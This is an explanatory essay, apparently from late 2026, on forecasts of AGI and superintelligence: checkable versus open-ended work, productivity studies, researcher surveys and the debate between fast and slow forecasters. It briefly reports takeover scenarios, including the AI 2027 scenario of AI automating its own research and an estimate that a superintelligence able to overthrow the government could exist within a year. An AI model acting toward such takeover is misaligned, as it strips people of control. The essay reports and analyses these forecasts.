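A computer can check the answers to nearly everything on the list, as it can with the proofs. A program can verify each step of a formal proof, run the translated code, or try to exploit the security flaw. Suppose one attempt in a thousand at a problem succeeds. With 10,000 independent attempts and a reliable checker, the chance of finding at least one correct answer is over 99.99%. Without a checker, you would have to pick one of the 10,000 answers at random, and you would be right one time in a thousand. Being able to discard wrong answers must have helped the Navier–Stokes agents a great deal, though they did not simply guess.

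Checking also helps with training, because reinforcement learning needs a score. In one case on Genewein and colleagues' list, AI agents proposed new uses for existing drugs and ranked one another's proposals. Agents can rank proposals in hours, but checking whether a drug works is slow because someone has to test it.

The results are strong evidence that AI can surpass people across the large category of intellectual work that can be checked. They are much weaker evidence about other intellectual work. The best models still fell short in Hong's tests of real work and in the tests of open-ended research. Sceptics should still be cautious, because people once thought that mathematical research needed exactly the kind of insight that machines lacked. Nobody has shown that judging a business plan is harder for a machine than proving the Riemann hypothesis, and the only difference may be that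 it is harder to train a machine to do it.

### From more code to more software

Programming is a good place to look for the gap because the job includes both kinds of work. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

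The two numbers are compatible if writing code is a fairly small part of producing software. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the effort, and deciding what to build, reviewing the code and dealing with customers take up the rest. If AI makes writing code 2.8 times as fast, the total effort falls to 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 0.77 of what it was, and the same people can release about 30% more software.

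Some of the extra code is also not good enough to use. In a March 2026 test described in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers judged code changes written by recent agents and would have rejected roughly half of them, although all had passed automatic tests. However, He and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

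These studies are evidence against simply extrapolating from benchmark scores to economic effects. Because they measure people using AI for part of a job, they are only weak evidence against superintelligence. If AI learned to do the other 64%, the bottleneck would disappear, and output could rise suddenly after years of modest gains.

### Training text and learning on the job

Scaling laws assume that developers can get more data as well as more compute. A common rule of thumb is to increase a model's size and its training text in the same proportion, so four times the compute calls for twice the text. If compute keeps growing fourfold a year, as it has recently, the text would have to grow 32-fold in five years. The amount people write is not growing nearly that fast, and companies have already collected most of the text that is easy to find online.

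Genewein and colleagues think that models may get past the shortage relatively smoothly by training on data they generate themselves, in simulations and in the real world. This works best when something can filter out the mistakes. A model can write a million proofs and learn from the ones that pass a checker, but it has no similar way to tell which of a million essays on foreign policy are worth learning from. Synthetic data could therefore widen the gap between checkable and open-ended work. By late 2026, a lack of text had not stopped pretraining from improving, at least at OpenAI, although the company measured the improvement on code, which is easier to generate and check than most text.

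The other weakness is continual learning, because a model with frozen weights has to rely on saved notes. METR's tests do not measure how much this matters, because the tasks are self-contained and the people attempting them are also newcomers, whom METR compares to new employees or freelance contractors. An experienced employee who knows the project is often much faster, but the tests do not compare the model with such a person.

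A newcomer is a fair comparison for a 12-hour task, since nobody becomes an expert in 12 hours. The comparison makes less sense for a task that takes a year, because people learn a great deal over that time and work differently in the later months. A machine might be able to do the same by keeping good notes. If the time horizon keeps doubling until it reaches months, frozen weights are probably not a serious obstacle. If it levels off at a few days or weeks while models keep improving at short tasks, weak continual learning would be an obvious possible explanation.

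## When researchers expect it and why they disagree

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work a man can do". Good wrote in the same year that somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the century ended. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists these and other dates that have passed:

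| Forecaster | Made in | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Allen Newell | 1958 | A computer will be world chess champion | 1968 |
| Simon | 1965 | Machines will be able to do any human work | 1985 |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine will exist | 2000 |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating AI will be substantially solved | 1997 |
| Minsky | 1970 | A machine will have the general intelligence of an average person | 1978 |
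| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Computers will have humanlike abilities | 2010 |

A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, 39 years after Simon and Newell predicted it would happen within ten. If Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do any human work was off by the same factor of nearly four, it will come true in 2043, though one case is not enough evidence to correct a forecast this way.

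### What a poor record implies

The list makes forecasters look worse than they are because it sorts forecasts only into falsified and open ones, with no place for those that came true. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts successes too. By September 2026 its editors had settled five of eleven forecasts. Only the forecast that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four failures included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the editors pick the "loudest" predictions, and extreme forecasts tend to be the loudest.

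Less famous researchers were more cautious. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a poll from the early 1970s in which Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. Fewer than a fifth expected it within twenty years, and the most popular answer was more than fifty years. At a conference in 2006, fifty years after the Dartmouth meeting, 100 of 123 voters thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it.

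Müller and Bostrom also note that predictions about AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", no matter when the question is asked. If people would say "25 years" whether the real wait was ten years or a hundred, their answer is no evidence of how long the wait will be. Many sceptics go further and treat the failed forecasts as a reason to expect a long wait, but that follows only if forecasters are still underestimating it.

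Recently, most forecasters have instead underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the last 18 months. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI did so in September 2026. Todd predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. By September 2026, it had scored 94%.

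Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were the furthest off. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. AI experts did better but also underestimated the pace of progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a forecast of six to 18 months for whatever they promised in six would have been fairly accurate.

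Todd chose which forecasts to score, and several of them concern benchmarks with checkable answers, where progress has been fastest. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. So the recent record is a reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress on test scores and mathematics, but not forecasts of slow change in other areas.

### Surveys of researchers

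Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They invited about 550 people from four groups, and 170 replied. The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. The mean year for a 50% chance was later, 2081, because respondents could answer no earlier than 2012 but as late as the year 5000.

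The combined median depends heavily on who replied. Of the 170 responses, 72 came from people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, and their median date for HLMI was 2040. The medians of the other three groups were between 2048 and 2050. The response rate was 65% in the artificial general intelligence group, 29% among the hundred most-cited AI authors and 10% among members of the Greek AI association. Two thirds of the responses came from people who had attended events that Müller or Bostrom organised or hosted.

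They also asked how soon HLMI would lead to machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions, which is close to a definition of superintelligence. The median respondent thought there was a 10% chance of this within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. The most-cited authors gave it a 5% chance within two years and a 50% chance within thirty. Few respondents could have had much evidence for their estimates, since nobody had yet measured how quickly AI speeds up AI research.

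Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) ran the largest survey. In 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in the main AI conferences and journals. Assuming that science continued undisrupted, the respondents' combined forecast gave a 10% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. Their forecast for machines being able to take over every occupation did not reach 50% until 2116.

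These two dates are very hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people could also do every job. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment, but the survey asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, not when employers would replace their staff. More likely, the researchers pictured different work when they read the two words, perhaps computer work for "tasks" and nursing or plumbing for "occupations". They probably had no settled opinion for the survey to measure, and the wording affected their answers.

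Sarma and colleagues report that even with a single definition, different framings can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. The statistical method matters too. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gave only three pairs of a year and a probability, so the analyst has to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance within 10 years and about 20% within 20. The same answers lead to a 50% chance after 50 years if the analyst extends them in a straight line, but after about 66 years if the analyst assumes the same chance in every remaining decade.

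A survey for AAAI's 2025 report on the future of AI research asked about methods instead of dates. About three quarters of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. Someone can doubt that scaling is enough and still expect researchers to find the missing methods within five years, so this result does not show that AGI is far away, although people often quote it as evidence of that. The term "current approaches" is also unclear, because companies keep adding new training methods to the old ones.

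### What moved in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey from April and May. Under its demanding definition of AGI, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human's cost.

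The median expert thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. These years all assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the experts' chances by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance passes 50% in about 2057, seven years later than the experts' median year. These figures are approximate because the medians come from separate answers.

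| Survey | Event | Median year | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Machines do most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 | 27 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2022 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2060 | 38 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Same | 2047 | 24 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Panel agrees that AI outperforms top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | 24 |

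Three of these four medians are about 25 years away, as Müller and Bostrom would have predicted from earlier forecasts. The definitions differ, so this may be a coincidence. But it would be surprising if thirteen years of progress had brought the event only three years closer, and the answer "25 years" may partly reflect a sense that it is possible but not imminent.

The opinions of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had also changed little since the summer of 2025. On a ten-level scale of technological importance, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9, experts' average expectation for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

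The panel's short-term forecasts were soon out of date. The median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The panel also answered before GPT-6 Astra, the solution of the Navier–Stokes problem and METR's report on Anthropic, so its members might now give a date earlier than 2050.

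People who follow AI more closely have shortened their estimates much more. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts of the time until AGI on the website Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, found that every group had shortened its estimates and that none seemed especially reliable.

### Forecasts of superintelligence within a few years

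The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once suggested a 60% chance of AGI by 2040 on the Limitless Podcast. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. He thinks AI will match the best people at AI research within a couple of years, and that automated research would then produce many years of progress in one.

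Patel's main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024 models could barely solve high school competition problems, and two years later AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the problem without being able to do either, and that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, so inventing topology mattered more than settling any one conjecture. AI companies mainly want a method that improves training and don't much care why it works.

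Patel also thinks that anyone persistent enough could find many useful methods by combining existing ideas. His example is the transformer, the 2017 neural network design behind today's language models. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas told him that people could have invented it two years earlier, because its main component, called attention, was already known.

This is a good argument, but the evidence from AI research is weaker than the analogy suggests. Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method and measured success with a number, as Patel's argument requires. The better model still achieved only 15% of the human method's gain for similar running time. Patel can reply that newer models are better and that companies spend far more than Epoch did. He mentions that the heaviest 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day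 to over $7,000 during the summer, but that doesn't show how much the agents helped. Anthropic's figure is more relevant. The company reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, though a lot depends on what counts as leading.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects superintelligence sooner still. Its members wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates were later. People often confuse the two. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and every other year less, considers 2027 the most likely year but may still see a 70% chance that superintelligence arrives later.

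Progress so far has been somewhat slower than the scenario predicted. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026) found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, their estimate was about 75%. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) calculated that a speedup of this size came five months earlier than in the scenario. Unless people deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. By this they mean a system so good that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI.

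Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined its board. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he estimated a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down.

### Forecasts of slower change

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in November. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that AI research will take off within three years on a roughly fixed stock of compute and data. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for high confidence that the feedback loop would run for many orders of magnitude before stopping. His median estimate for full automation is 2040.

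Erdil, sometimes presented as the sceptic, has also changed his position. One argument in his earlier podcast with Besiroglu, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, was that the Industrial Revolution needed more than horsepower. Agriculture, transport, law and finance all had to change at about the same time, and very smart AI would likewise be only one of many things the economy needs. That remains a good reason to expect a gap between having capable AI and automating everything. Someone could accept it and still agree with Patel about 2030, because an AI that matches every expert would still need time to build the factories and robots.

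Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, disagrees with Patel more directly. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026), he fully agrees that models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of chips. He expects this to make experiments far easier, but not to make the models "dramatically different in nature". Good ideas would then become the scarce resource. On this view, researchers at AI companies see their engineering problems disappearing and wrongly infer that the rest of the problem is too.

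Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan disagree with the short forecasts in a different way. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and rejects the view of it as a separate species. They do not use "normal" to mean unimportant, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that it does not mean mundane or predictable either. They add that anyone who came to share their view because a model was disappointing may have misunderstood it.

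Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Their main example is clinical trials. Suppose it takes four years to discover a drug and eight to test it. If AI cuts discovery to a day, patients get the drug after about eight years instead of twelve, only a third sooner. Unlike some sceptics, Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether people could make testing faster, for instance by simulating part of it on computers.

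Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and Melanie Mitchell have long been among the best-known critics of claims that AGI is close. LeCun has argued for years that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence, and that machines need to learn how the physical world works and use that knowledge to plan. The goal he proposed with Goldfeder and Wyder in 2026 is nearly as ambitious as superintelligence, so he and Patel disagree about how to get there and how long it will take. Patel could agree that the necessary methods are missing and still expect AI to find them.

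Marcus was impressed by Astra in September but still expected trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. He has been wrong about timing at least once. After Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", as Todd recounts. He may still be right about open-ended work, since the mathematical results do not test it.

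Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued in a 2021 essay that people keep predicting AI too early because they make the same few mistakes. One is assuming that progress on a narrow task is a step along a continuous path to general intelligence. She also warned that tasks people find easy can be the hardest for machines. Today's systems fit that warning well, as they can prove theorems but can't reliably run a shop. Language models fit her other point less well, because training them on the narrow task of predicting text produced a wide range of abilities.

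### What the disagreement is about

Patel and Kapoor agree on more than one would expect. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that current models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He calls it naive to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. Erdil expects huge changes within his lifetime. Most of their remaining disagreement is about four questions.

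One disagreement is over whether skill at tasks with checkable results carries over to other work. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between the two and plan to keep testing AI agents on open-ended research. Patel thinks much less skill needs to carry over than people often assume, because if AI research itself is checkable enough, AI can automate that first and learn other kinds of work later.

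Researchers also disagree about whether AI research would speed itself up. In the growth model, this depends on whether the effect of extra research effort outweighs that of rising difficulty. Erdil and Kokotajlo both name this disagreement as the main reason their dates differ, and nobody has good enough data to settle it.

People also disagree about new methods, though more about who will find them than about whether AI needs them. LeCun and Lambert think the missing ideas will be hard to find. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as poor data efficiency to "melt away" once AI has automated the research. If Lambert is right that AI helps much more with engineering than with ideas, those weaknesses will remain however much engineering a company automates.

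Finally, some people forecast capability and others forecast adoption. Patel could be right that AI will match every expert in 2030 even if most hospitals and law firms still work much as they do now in 2035. That would fit the view of Kapoor and colleagues, who would be surprised if expert-level AI transformed medicine within a year or two of its arrival.

Both sides should expect different things by the end of 2028:

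| Question | If Patel and Kokotajlo are right | If the slower forecasts are right |
|---|---|---|
| Does checkable skill carry over? | Expert reviewers accept papers that AI agents wrote without help | Reviewers keep rejecting them, while scores on checkable tests rise |
| Does research speed itself up? | Progress at AI companies goes from about twice its old pace to many times that, without a matching rise in compute | The speed-up levels off, as experiments or judgement become the bottleneck |
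| Who finds new methods? | AI invents training methods as important as the transformer | People still supply most of the important ideas |
| How fast is adoption? | Little need change in the wider economy before AI research is automated | Firms use AI widely, but employment and output change gradually |

The last row is the least useful for deciding between the two sides, because both expect the economy to lag behind the technology. The second row is the most useful, because Erdil would have to revise his forecast a great deal if progress at several companies went to ten times its old pace with roughly constant compute, and Kokotajlo would have to do the same if it stayed at about twice the old pace through 2028.

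Erdil has made some firmer predictions for 2027. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop, and robots that can do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year, so both would have been too optimistic if AI still could not beat an ordinary video game.

Waiting to see whether superintelligence arrives is a poor way to decide between forecasts. Kokotajlo gives it at least a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Erdil gives it about 20%. If it does not arrive by then, the probability of that outcome was 80% on Erdil's view and 50% on Kokotajlo's. If you had considered the two views equally likely, you should now give Erdil's a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or about 62%, which is only 12 points more than before. Evidence from the intermediate steps towards superintelligence can be much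 stronger.

### How far to trust the forecasters

No group of forecasters is both well informed and disinterested. People who work at AI companies have seen unreleased models, but they also gain from optimism. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's suspicion that people make some of the boldest claims about AI with "at least one eye on marketing", but company leaders did better than superforecasters in Todd's comparison. Commercial interest also doesn't explain the latest disagreements very well. Erdil works for Google DeepMind and predicts one of the later dates, while Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI, predicts one of the earliest. Sceptics can have interests too, since people buy their books and fund their institutes. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, published their forecast while launching an organisation to study bottlenecks.

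Academic surveys are less influenced by commercial interests but have their own selection problems. People who think a question is silly are less likely to answer it. Publishing papers about neural networks also does not train people in forecasting. Superforecasters have that training, but their record comes mostly from questions about politics and world events over a year or so, and they know less about AI. No group has a good record of forecasting AGI, because the only forecasts of its arrival that have been settled so far are those whose dates passed without it.

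Forecasts also jump after striking results. The median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Such a revision can be reasonable, since surprising evidence ought to change people's minds. But a good forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of her next revision. If she expects to move her date earlier next year, she already has a reason to move it now. The repeated shifts towards earlier dates suggest that many researchers have been reacting too slowly, though they might also result from a run of surprises that will not continue.

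The AI Futures Project's forecasts have at least moved in both directions, getting later after *AI 2027* and then earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for AI replacing a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. He did so partly because of better data, but he also cut the time horizon he thought such a system would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That assumption is not very secure if one good model can change it by a factor of three, and with time horizons doubling every four months, this change alone would bring the date forward by about six months.

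The November forecasts also rely on some of the same evidence. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people revising their dates in response to METR's report on Anthropic. Patel cites the report, and the AI Futures Project based its update on it. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, several apparently separate forecasts will turn out too early for the same reason.

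Nearly all these forecasts are also conditional. Müller and Bostrom asked people to assume no major disruption to science, and Christiano and the AI Futures Project assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, though forecasters often hope that governments will. If someone thinks superintelligence has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 without a slowdown, and that there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past 2030, the overall chance is 45%. Newspapers usually leave out the condition.
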